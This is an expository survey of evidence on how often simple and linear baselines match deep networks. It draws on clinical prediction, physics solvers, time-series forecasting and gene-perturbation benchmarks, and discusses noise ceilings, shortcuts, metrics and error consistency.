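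A linear method can recover most of the improvement and still make many more errors than the best method. On the Segmentation dataset, the linear method recovered 91% of the improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, almost six times the best method's 1.4%. In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) replied that new methods can be important progress even if people oversell them. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that methods had advanced substantially and that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for a machine that reads zip codes. But he doubted that small advantages persist in practice, where the population changes, the labels are uncertain and some mistakes are more serious than others.

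The argument depends on a simple model being able to find some predictive pattern. In XOR, neither input predicts the output by itself, so the first step gains nothing. Hand considered such patterns exceedingly rare in real data. That is plausible for a table whose columns experts chose because each one is informative, but much less plausible for pixels, where linear models do badly.

### Counts from medicine and physics

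Medicine has the most systematic comparisons. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, searched for every study from January 2016 to August 2017 that used both logistic regression and a machine learning method to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. They found 71 studies with 282 usable comparisons. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. Machine learning performed better on average in the other 137, which had problems such as choosing predictors differently for each method or an unclear testing procedure.

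The reviewers measured differences in ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which stretches the scale near 1. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, machine learning's advantage of 0.34 in the biased comparisons corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85. In the fair comparisons, the average difference was zero, and its 95% confidence interval corresponds to AUCs of about 0.77 to 0.83 for machine learning, so either method could still have a modest average advantage. The average would also be zero if machine learning won half the comparisons and lost the other half by similar amounts, so it doesn't measure how often the two methods tied.

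Most of this evidence is not about deep networks. Only 26 of the studies used neural networks, and only three clearly used more than one hidden layer. The review excluded images, signals and data with very many variables, and the typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such data suit logistic regression because the samples are small, the measurements are noisy, and the few predictors have roughly linear effects. They find that machine learning is inconsistently better on such tables but clearly better on medical images and text.

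More recent reviews have had mixed results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which covers models that predict when removing a clot won't help a stroke patient, found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning and deep learning. The machine learning models' AUCs varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98. But *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection*, a meta-analysis of models for detecting pancreatic cancer from health records, found significantly higher AUCs for neural networks than for logistic regression. The studies it covered differed enormously, so differences in their populations may account for part of that advantage.

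Counting how often a simple model wins can be misleading. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* reports that logistic regression was the best model in seven of 17 studies, but that count would include any study that tried little else. Small studies also almost always produce ties, because they can't reliably detect small differences between models. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885. With 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, twice the gap between its best and worst models.

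Networks pretrained on large collections of health records beat simple baselines on some tasks but not others. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces scores from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark. On outcomes such as admission to intensive care, a pretrained network named CLMBR had an average AUC of 0.824, against 0.719 for logistic regression. On predicting new diagnoses, CLMBR scored 0.707 and logistic regression 0.749. A larger pretrained model in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025), with eight billion parameters, beat the simple baselines on four of six tasks. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), pretrained networks predicted cancer three years ahead better than an XGBoost model did one year ahead, although the XGBoost model used only patients' diagnoses.

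In a physics review, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined how often machine learning was compared with weak baselines, rather than how often simple baselines match deep networks. They looked for every article that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of 82 such articles, 76 reported that machine learning outperformed the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a fast, less accurate network with a slow, highly accurate solver, without reducing the solver's accuracy to make it faster. Others had chosen an inefficient solver.

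The review then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solvers won seven. Those ten came mostly from highly cited articles, so 70% is not an estimate for the rest. The winning solvers are also not simple models, since numerical analysts developed them over decades. The review shows how often published wins rested on poor comparisons, which is a reason to distrust counts of wins in the literature, but it doesn't show how often a simple model would have tied.

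Ellington and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. In recommender systems, simpler methods often outperformed six of the seven neural methods that researchers could reproduce. On a benchmark of 45 tables, decision-tree methods beat neural networks on medium-sized datasets. Simple baselines were also competitive at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. But people tend to check a field when they already suspect that its baselines are weak, so these counts probably overstate how common the problem is elsewhere.

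### Forecasting, then and now

In time-series forecasting, comparisons between simple baselines and deep networks can go out of date quickly. The task is to predict the next values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from its past values. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers designed for long forecasts with one-layer linear models, which compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear models were more accurate across nine datasets.

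*QuLTSF* (2024) describes the two variants that Zeng and colleagues also proposed. DLinear splits the series into a moving average and a remainder, fits a linear map to each and adds the two forecasts. A moving average is a weighted sum, so the whole model is equivalent to a single linear map. NLinear subtracts the last observed value from the input and adds it back to the forecast. It is also linear, but if every past value rises by 10, so does every forecast, which helps when a series drifts to a new level. Zeng and colleagues presented their linear model as a baseline for better designs, and noted that one layer can hardly follow a series whose behaviour changes abruptly.

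The transformers that lost were trained on each dataset separately. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that a time-series foundation model first trains on a large and varied collection of series, then forecasts a new one from its history alone, with no further training. *t0* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, states that on public benchmarks the best of these models now beat baselines tuned to each task. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the common benchmarks include classical statistical models and the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the last cycle. It also cites work on contamination, which occurs when a model's training collection contains series from the benchmark.

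*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared six foundation models with four simpler methods on 30 datasets. The simpler methods were the seasonal naive rule; ARIMA, which predicts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors; ETS, which gives older observations steadily less weight; and XGBoost. They were trained on between 2% and 100% of each training set, while the foundation models were not trained on any of it. On 16 datasets, the best foundation model beat the best simple method at every training size. On the other 14, a simple method caught up at some training size, and on six of those it needed no more than 5% of the data. With all the data, a simple method was ahead on 12 of the 30 datasets.

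That number could be off in either direction. ARIMA and ETS were fit to at most the latest 200 points, which may have made them less accurate, but the foundation models were not the newest. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested more recent ones, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, on records of business and hospital processes. Most of the foundation models beat both baselines without any tuning, and the newest did so by particularly large margins. The baselines were not strong, however, since XGBoost had larger errors on the hospital data than the seasonal naive rule.

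A one-layer linear model was competitive with the forecasting transformers of 2022, but this no longer holds for the best networks. Simple methods more broadly still win on many individual series. Jerome and Simon couldn't find an easy way to tell which ones. They trained a random forest, a method based on decision trees, to predict from four properties of a dataset whether and how early a simple method would catch up. It was right 40.0% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 53.3% of the time.

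### Tasks with no simple rival

Protein structure prediction is the best-known scientific task on which no simple model comes close to a deep network. AlphaFold, a deep network, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. A model that adds up separate contributions from each amino acid can't represent which distant parts of the chain will end up side by side. Ellington and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a major advance, but their 36 tasks don't include structure prediction.

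Simple baselines also fall short on open-ended language tasks. A weighted sum of word counts can classify a review as positive or negative, but it can't write one, translate it or turn a description into a program. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) argue for small, classical tools on tables of software engineering data, but they say they don't expect their conclusions to extend to translation, summarization, code generation, vision or speech. In the experiment by Ellington and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did a job that none of the models it built could have done. It had to read the documentation for an unfamiliar scientific problem, choose a method and write a working program without a trial run, and it produced valid predictions in 157 of 180 attempts.

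Studies of simple baselines rarely include tasks that a simple baseline cannot attempt. Ellington and colleagues included only classification and regression, and excluded generative models. Any rate from their study therefore applies only to problems with a fixed set of inputs and a label or number to predict.

### What rate the evidence supports

Even within that study, the rate depends on what counts as a match. The baseline reached the network's score on a third of the tasks, at least 95.5% of the network's improvement on half, and at least 50% of it on five sixths. The strictest count probably misses some real ties, since a baseline exactly as good as the network would score slightly lower about half the time by chance. The 36 tasks also aren't a random sample. If they were, 12 matches would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so even that range is too narrow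 as an estimate for scientific deep learning in general.

No comparable figure exists for linear models. Hand's two ties in ten datasets are too few and too old to provide one, Christodoulou and colleagues report an average difference and not a share of ties, and Ellington and colleagues don't report how often a linear model alone would have been enough. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a linear model matches a third of deep networks. It does show that when a new network predicts a label or a number from scientific data, a model that needs little compute will quite often do about as well. A published win for the network is weak evidence to the contrary if the comparison lacked a strong baseline.

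## Shallow task, shallow benchmark or unfair comparison

A simple model can match a deep network for at least five reasons. The outcome may be too noisy, or the examples too few, for any model to learn more. The dataset may contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label there but not in the wider problem. The metric may not measure what the better model gets right. The researchers may have tuned the network badly. Or the simple model may use fixed features that already include the necessary nonlinear transformations.

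These reasons have different consequences. If noise is responsible, the task is shallow, which means that the available inputs support little beyond a simple rule, and an elaborate account of what a network learned from them is suspect. If a shortcut or an insensitive metric is responsible, the benchmark is shallow, and the real problem may have plenty of structure for a better test to reveal. Bad tuning and powerful fixed features make the comparison unfair, so the tie says little about the task. Each explanation has its own test:

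| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much noise or too little data | Compare both models with a noise ceiling, and train both on growing amounts of data | Both are at the ceiling, or the network pulls ahead once it has more data |
| Shortcut | Alter the test set so that the suspected pattern no longer predicts the label | Scores fall sharply |
| Insensitive metric | Score predictions whose quality is already known | A nearly perfect prediction scores little better than an uninformative one |
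| Badly tuned network | Give both models the same tuning budget | The network pulls ahead |
| Fixed features did the work | Replace the features with random or shuffled ones | The simple model falls behind |

Several explanations can be true of the same tie, so a positive result on one test doesn't make the others unnecessary.

### Noise ceilings and learning curves

A noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much the outcome varies between repeated measurements. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, estimate it for experiments on cells. They randomly split the cells given the same treatment in half and use the average of one half to predict the other. A model that does as well as this "technical duplicate" makes errors about as large as the experiment's own errors.

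The estimate of the ceiling is conservative, so a model that equals the duplicate may still have room to improve. Suppose n cells vary around the true mean with variance σ². The mean of each half then has variance 2σ²/n, and the expected squared difference between the two means is 4σ²/n. A model that predicted the true mean exactly would have an expected squared error of only σ²/n against the mean of all n cells. The ceiling also measures only how reproducible the outcome is. Two models may both fall far short of it because the inputs lack the information they need.

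A learning curve, which plots a model's score against the number of training examples, can show whether a network would improve with more data. Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images versus machine-learning datasets*, drew such curves for linear models, kernel methods and deep networks. On small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, kernel methods beat linear models and deep networks beat both. On brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, linear models predicted age and sex about as well as the more complex models at every sample size. The linear models had not reached their limit, since they were still improving as the samples approached 10,000 people.

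Schulz and colleagues also added noise to the images of digits and clothes, which shrank the advantage of the nonlinear models. Noise in brain scans could hide nonlinear patterns in the same way. This fits the earlier calculation by Lin and colleagues, in which imperfect measurement weakens nonlinear relationships more than linear ones.

Abrol and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion in 2021, in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*. They objected that in unfavourable comparisons, deep networks are often trained on measurements that experts have already extracted from the scans, which prevents the networks from learning their own features. When they trained deep networks on structural scans, the networks outperformed standard methods and benefited strongly from more data. The tie that Schulz and colleagues found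 therefore seems to depend on their inputs and networks, and is poor evidence that brain scans contain only linear information about age.

### Switching genes on and off

Biologists have argued about all five explanations in one field, predicting how a cell responds when a gene is switched on or off. In a typical experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to activate or suppress ("perturb") a different gene in each group of cells. They then count the RNA molecules each cell has made from thousands of genes, which shows how active those genes are, and average the counts over each group to get an expression profile. The task is to predict this profile for a gene or pair of genes whose perturbation is not in the training data. Counting the RNA destroys the cell, so researchers compare perturbed cells with separate, untreated control cells.

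Good predictions could save many experiments in drug development and would support strong claims about what a network has learned. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of one model, Geneformer, as writing that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics", meaning the networks through which genes regulate each other.

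Three baselines make no use of such an understanding. The "no change" baseline always predicts the control profile. The "mean" baseline averages all the perturbed profiles in the training set and gives this same answer for every new gene. The additive baseline is for pairs, and adds up the changes that each gene causes alone:

prediction for A and B = control + (A alone − control) + (B alone − control)

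If activating gene A raises the log expression of a third gene by 0.8, and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the additive baseline predicts a rise of 1.3 when both are activated. A measured rise of only 0.9 would mean that the two genes buffer each other, while a rise of 1.8 would mean that they act in synergy. Biologists call such a deviation a genetic interaction when it is too large to be noise. The additive baseline can't predict these interactions because they are defined as deviations from it.

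Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep models with simple linear baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of the models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models pretrained on large collections of cells. The other two, GEARS and CPA, are smaller models for perturbation data. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not built to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step that turned their outputs into expression profiles.

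The test on pairs used leukaemia cells in which an earlier study had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, and the researchers repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed profiles over the 1,000 most active genes:

error = √Σ(predicted − observed)²

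All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Other selections of genes and a correlation measure gave the same overall result. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary from one perturbation to another.

None of the models beat the "no change" baseline at finding genetic interactions. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its output differed enough from the additive prediction. The baseline can find interactions by this test because it differs most from the additive prediction where the single effects add up to a large change, which is where buffering can be largest. Buffering was also more common than synergy, at 2.3% of the measured values against 0.6%.

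To test predictions for single genes that were never perturbed in the training data, the researchers used three other datasets and added a linear model. It describes each measured gene by ten numbers and each perturbed gene by another ten, and gets these numbers from the training data by a standard linear method. Fitting the model means choosing a 10 × 10 table of weights that links the two descriptions. No deep model in this test consistently beat either the linear model or the mean. The researchers left out scFoundation because most of the genes it required were missing from the data, and CPA because it isn't designed for unseen genes.

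### Was there anything left to predict?

The mean baseline leaves a large part of the reproducible response unexplained, at least on bigger datasets. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested over 600 models, many of them on a dataset in which experimenters had suppressed about 2,000 genes in each of four cell lines. Most of the models combined a gene embedding (a list of numbers that describes a gene) with a simple rule that predicts the average response of the genes with the most similar embeddings. In leukaemia cells, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated limit set by experimental error. A network that combined many embeddings reached the limit in two cell lines and closed 86% and 53% of the gap in the other two. Experimental error therefore can't be the general reason why networks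 only match the mean baseline.

Too little data is a better candidate explanation. Cole and colleagues also found no clear advantage over simple baselines on the dataset of activated genes from the pairs test, which has 105 single genes. The advantage appeared on the dataset with 2,000 genes. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the experimenters activated genes in one dataset and suppressed them in the other, and chose the genes for different reasons. Training the same models on growing random samples of the larger dataset would be a cleaner test.

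An average over a whole test set can also hide perturbations on which simple rules fail. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, measures how much of the achievable improvement a simple baseline captures for each perturbation. Ellington and colleagues used a similar ratio, but they set its upper end with a deep network's score, whereas this paper uses controls. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations and did poorly on about 30%. Three deep models, including scGPT and GEARS, beat the baselines on the evaluations where the baselines did poorly. They recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Perturbations were hard for the baselines mainly when their effects were unlike the average response. A deep network and a baseline can therefore tie on the whole test set even when the task is shallow for only some genes.

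### The response that most perturbations share

Many perturbations damage or stress cells, and stressed cells change in similar ways whichever gene was perturbed. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) argue that this shared response inflates the scores of both deep models and simple baselines. In one of their datasets, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. Researchers also often choose genes with related functions to perturb, which makes the responses even more similar.

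A model's predictions can correlate highly with the truth even if they miss the effects specific to a perturbation. Suppose every perturbation raises gene 1 by 4 and lowers gene 2 by 4, and one also raises gene 3 by 1 and lowers gene 4 by 1. The true changes for that perturbation are (4, −4, 1, −1). A model that predicts only the shared part, (4, −4, 0, 0), has a correlation of 0.97 with the truth. Even a model that predicts the specific part with the wrong signs, (4, −4, −1, 1), has a correlation of 0.88.

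Measuring each change from the average perturbed cell instead of the control cells removes the inflation. The shared part disappears, and the true changes become (0, 0, 1, −1). The model with only the shared part now predicts no change, and the model with the specific part backwards has a correlation of −1 with the true changes.

In ten datasets, Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each perturbation's effect matched the average effect. Datasets with closer matches had higher scores on the usual correlation metrics, and the correlation between match and score was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. They also removed perturbed cells from one dataset until the phases of the cell cycle were about as common as among the controls, and scores fell significantly. This is good evidence that the response shared across perturbations acts as a shortcut. That response may be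 real biology, but a model that has learned only this can't distinguish the effects of perturbing different genes.

The shortcut explains why scores were high, but switching to the new reference didn't vindicate the deep models. Every method did poorly on unseen single genes, and scGPT was only marginally ahead. scGPT's predictions did capture some specific information, partly distinguishing perturbations that destabilize chromosomes from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.73. No other method was substantially better than chance at this.

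The argument also applies less to the distance measure that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly used, because subtracting the same reference r from both profiles leaves their difference unchanged: (predicted − r) − (observed − r) = predicted − observed. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that correlation measured from control cells favours the mean baseline. But they object that correlation measured from the average perturbed cell is harder to interpret and lacks an obvious good baseline.

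Selecting the data can create a similar problem when the task is to predict whether a gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays the same. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote for each gene, which ignores perturbation-specific information. It was 62% to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data, so the curation had evidently made a simple rule look much better than it is.

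### Scores that miss the genes that change

A perturbation usually changes only a small fraction of genes, so a prediction of no change can score well on distance measures. Suppose that a perturbation changes ten of 1,000 genes by 1 each and does not affect the rest. A prediction of no change is wrong about all ten, but its mean squared error is only 0.01. A model that gets all ten exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has a mean squared error of 0.022, more than twice as large. A biologist looking for the affected genes would still prefer the model's prediction.

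Mejia and colleagues propose to weight the errors:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ is large if gene i responds differently to this perturbation than to the others. If the ten genes shared all the weight, the first prediction would have an error of 1 and the second an error of 0. But a model could then predict large changes in the other 990 genes without any penalty. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze make this objection to scores that cover only the most affected genes.

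Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, made the broadest case against the usual metrics. They checked how well 13 metrics separated good predictions from uninformative ones on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and correlation measured relative to control cells often separated them poorly. On the better metrics, deep models outperformed the mean, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

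Choosing metrics by testing them on predictions of known quality is much better than choosing them by which model wins. But a metric chosen to score uninformative predictions low will tend to score the mean baseline low too, so beating the mean on it is a modest achievement. Beating the linear and additive baselines is more impressive, because their predictions vary with the perturbation. Shift Bioscience (2025), the company that released the study, uses the kind of model being tested to look for drug targets and has an interest in its success.

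*AmbiModBench* (2026) tests metrics in finer steps. Its developers mixed the average response m with an independent measurement q of the true response:

prediction = (1 − a)m + aq

As a increases from 0 to 1, the prediction goes from uninformative to about as good as a repeated experiment, so a useful score should improve too. The developers also shuffled the genes in q. Some distribution-based scores are unaffected by this because they ignore which genes changed, so a model could predict the right set of changes in entirely the wrong genes and still score well.

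*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics and found that the ranking depended heavily on the metric. Correlations between predicted and observed profiles were above 0.95 on most datasets, even though many models failed to identify the affected genes. When a perturbation has little effect, a model can get such a correlation by predicting an unperturbed cell. PerturbNet, a deep model, was clearly the best at identifying affected genes, with an average overlap of 0.56 between its predicted genes and the observed ones. When two genes were perturbed together and the training data included a perturbation of at least one of them, additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models.

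### Default settings and borrowed features

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the deep models with their default settings as far as possible and limited fine-tuning to three days, so some might have done better with more work. They asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse. The simple baselines also had little or no tuning. The additive baseline has no settings, and the linear model used the same ten dimensions throughout.

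Other experiments suggest that training choices affect how well a network predicts. Cole and colleagues fine-tuned one foundation model in two ways, and compared with leaving its embeddings unchanged, one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Mejia and colleagues report that training GEARS with their weighted error instead of the ordinary one improved its predictions and made them less similar to one another. Testing a network with default settings can therefore underestimate it, though only a comparison with equal tuning budgets would show by how much.

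Some earlier comparisons were unfair to linear models. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. Beating such a model shows only that scGPT is better than a trivial predictor.

Fixed features matter more for the linear model than for the mean and additive baselines, which have no gene embeddings. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the linear model embeddings from scGPT and GEARS, it performed at least as well as those networks with their own final layers. But the embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation were not consistently better than the linear model's usual features. The best linear model took its features from a separate set of perturbation experiments, which used a different cell line for two of the three datasets. This suggests that features learned from a few measured responses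 are more useful for this task than those learned from millions of ordinary cells.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested whether pretraining helps scGPT by training it on perturbation data once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. The average correlation scores differed by only 0.004, well within the variation between runs. Removing the transformer, the main part of the network, also made no significant difference, although the full network took about 20 times as long to train.

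Their own baseline predicts the mean for every gene except the perturbed one, which it sets to zero if the experimenters suppressed it and doubles if they activated it. It beat GEARS by 0.08 and scGPT by 0.11 on the same score. That score uses control cells as its reference, so predicting the shared response probably helped. The result shows that a model can do well on this metric with only one piece of biological knowledge built in, but not that the baseline can predict how one gene affects another.

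Embeddings from other sources can make a large difference. Cole and colleagues found that, with the same simple rule, some embeddings did no better than random ones, while those based on known protein interactions did best. Three methods more complex than the rule did not outperform it when given the same embedding, although two of them needed about 1,000 hours of GPU time each. Most of the performance here came from the features. Calling such a model a simple baseline would obscure the fact that its inputs depend on decades of biology and often on a separate neural network.

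Random features are a useful control for claims that embeddings improve performance. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) compares foundation models with random features of matched capacity and with shuffled features, under a decision rule fixed in advance. If random features do just as well, the improvement comes from having more inputs to fit rather than from information in the embeddings.

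### What the comparisons settle

The 2025 result holds for the models, settings and metrics it covered, and independent groups have found similar ties, but it doesn't hold for deep learning on this task in general. By 2026, models with suitable embeddings clearly beat the mean on large datasets, and deep models beat simple baselines on perturbations with unusual effects. Additive predictions remain hard to beat for gene pairs when each gene's individual effect is known. No method that Li and colleagues tested could reliably predict a known perturbation's effect in a new cell type.

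No single explanation covers all these findings. Shared responses and insensitive metrics account for many of the high scores, and small datasets probably account for some of the ties. Researchers still disagree about which metric is right, partly because the answer depends on what the predictions are for. Both sides want more tests on outcomes that biologists care about. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting how fast cells multiply or how exhausted immune cells become, and Viñas Torné and colleagues want to know whether predicted profiles can answer such practical questions.

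Unlike these tests, *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) examines how a network computes its prediction. It studies a more recent kind of model, which combines a foundation model with a transformer that predicts the response. The transformer's first attention layer represents each perturbation as one direction in a low-dimensional space. Swapping in another perturbation's direction made the model predict that perturbation's response. Predictions were reliable mainly when the true response resembled one in the training data, which may be why such models often do no better than a linear or mean baseline. The pattern was clearest in one of the models, and in another model some of the information bypassed this layer.

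## Equal scores and equal functions

A test score measures how many predictions a model got right, but not which ones. The baseline strength that Ellington and colleagues measured depends only on scores, so a baseline can match a network on that measure and still get different cases wrong. To find out whether two models behave alike, one has to compare their predictions one by one, preferably also on inputs unlike those in the test set.

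### Shared errors

Suppose a linear spam filter and a deep network each classify 90 of 100 emails correctly. With two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they get the same ten emails wrong, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they agree on 80. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 emails, so agreement on 94 is only 12 more than independent errors would produce on average.

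Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for chance agreement with a measure named error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two filters share seven errors and each makes three of its own, so their kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same emails, 0 is the value expected if their errors are independent, and a negative value means they share fewer errors than chance would produce. With more than two classes, two different wrong answers still count as agreement.

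*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of answers that one of two equally accurate models would have to copy from the other, assuming it produced the rest independently. A filter that copied two thirds of the network's answers would get a kappa of 0.67.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If the network is 97% accurate and the linear model 90%, kappa can't exceed 0.44, even if the linear model makes every error the network makes. If one model makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 test cases, and wider for very accurate models. They also found that many published differences between image networks in their consistency with people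 were not statistically significant.

Wrong labels in the test data can raise kappa. Suppose five of the 100 emails are mislabeled and both filters classify them correctly. Both are then marked wrong on the same five emails, and kappa is about 0.47 even if their other errors are independent. Blurred photographs and ambiguous sentences can have a similar effect. A useful reference value is the kappa between two copies of the network trained from different random weights. A linear model at 0.67 behaves almost like another copy if the copies reach only 0.70 with each other, but clearly doesn't if they reach 0.95.

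Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of different designs make very similar errors. On silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Networks and people are both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, but the consistency between their errors was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. Near-equal accuracy on a standard benchmark therefore did not mean that networks and people would find the same unusual images difficult.

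### Fitting the labels and fitting the network

A linear baseline learns from the true labels, and its score measures how well a weighted sum can do the task. A surrogate model learns from the network's outputs, right or wrong, and its fidelity measures how closely a simple model can imitate the network. The score and the fidelity can differ. If a network mistakes every tench for a goldfish, a good surrogate should repeat the mistake, even though a good baseline should label the tench correctly.

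Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures fidelity for networks that predict a number. His linearity score compares a network f with the linear model g that imitates it best:

λ = 1 − (average squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

The linearity score is an R² with the network's outputs in place of the true values. It is 1 if the network is exactly linear on the data, and about 0 if the best linear imitation is no better than a constant. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x · sin(x) with noise added. The network had an R² of 0.98 with the true values, while the baseline's R², the surrogate's R² and the linearity score were all about −0.01.

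Eshbaugh found a more surprising result on a dataset of medical insurance costs. The surrogate copied the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear baseline did. The R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the baseline and 0.67 for the surrogate.

If a network's output were exactly the average cost for people with a given set of inputs, the linear model closest to the network would also be the one closest to the costs, so the surrogate and the baseline would be identical. The linearity score would then be the baseline's R² divided by the network's, or 0.78 / 0.87 ≈ 0.90. We should therefore expect a score of around 0.9 when a baseline comes this close, and the remaining tenth contains everything the network adds to the baseline.

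The surrogate's drop below the baseline must have another cause, either errors in the network or differences in how Eshbaugh fitted the models. If all the scores come from the same data, network errors that a linear correction could remove would have to make up 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained. That seems a lot for a network that predicts so well. Eshbaugh doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs for this dataset, so the size of the drop deserves little weight. Regardless of its size, a surrogate can reproduce nearly all the variation in a network's output and still miss the part that made the network worth using.

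Two models with nearly identical outputs can also respond very differently to small changes in their input. The outputs of g(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of g is always 1, while the slope of f ranges from −9 to 11. Many methods for explaining a network's predictions use slopes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) defines the gap between a network and its surrogate as the squared difference between their slopes, and notes that their explanations can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

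*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in language models. It compared neural models with each other, not with linear ones, to find out when a model with public weights can stand in for one without. Eleven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini, answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds of the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences affected it. Over all pairs of models, the median r² (the squared correlation) was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for the changes.

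The higher number is partly due to most of the models answering correctly. For one Llama model and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found an r² between log-odds of 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 over questions whose correct answer was true and 0.35 over those whose correct answer was false. When both models in a pair were right, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse. Similarly, an accurate linear model and an accurate deep network will have correlated outputs simply because both follow the label, so comparing their outputs within each class is a fairer test of similarity.

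### Do networks learn the linear rule first?

The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect them to overlap with linear models more than equal scores guarantee. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a few examples. If this process tends to find a linear rule before anything more complicated, even a very nonlinear network may behave like a linear model early in training.

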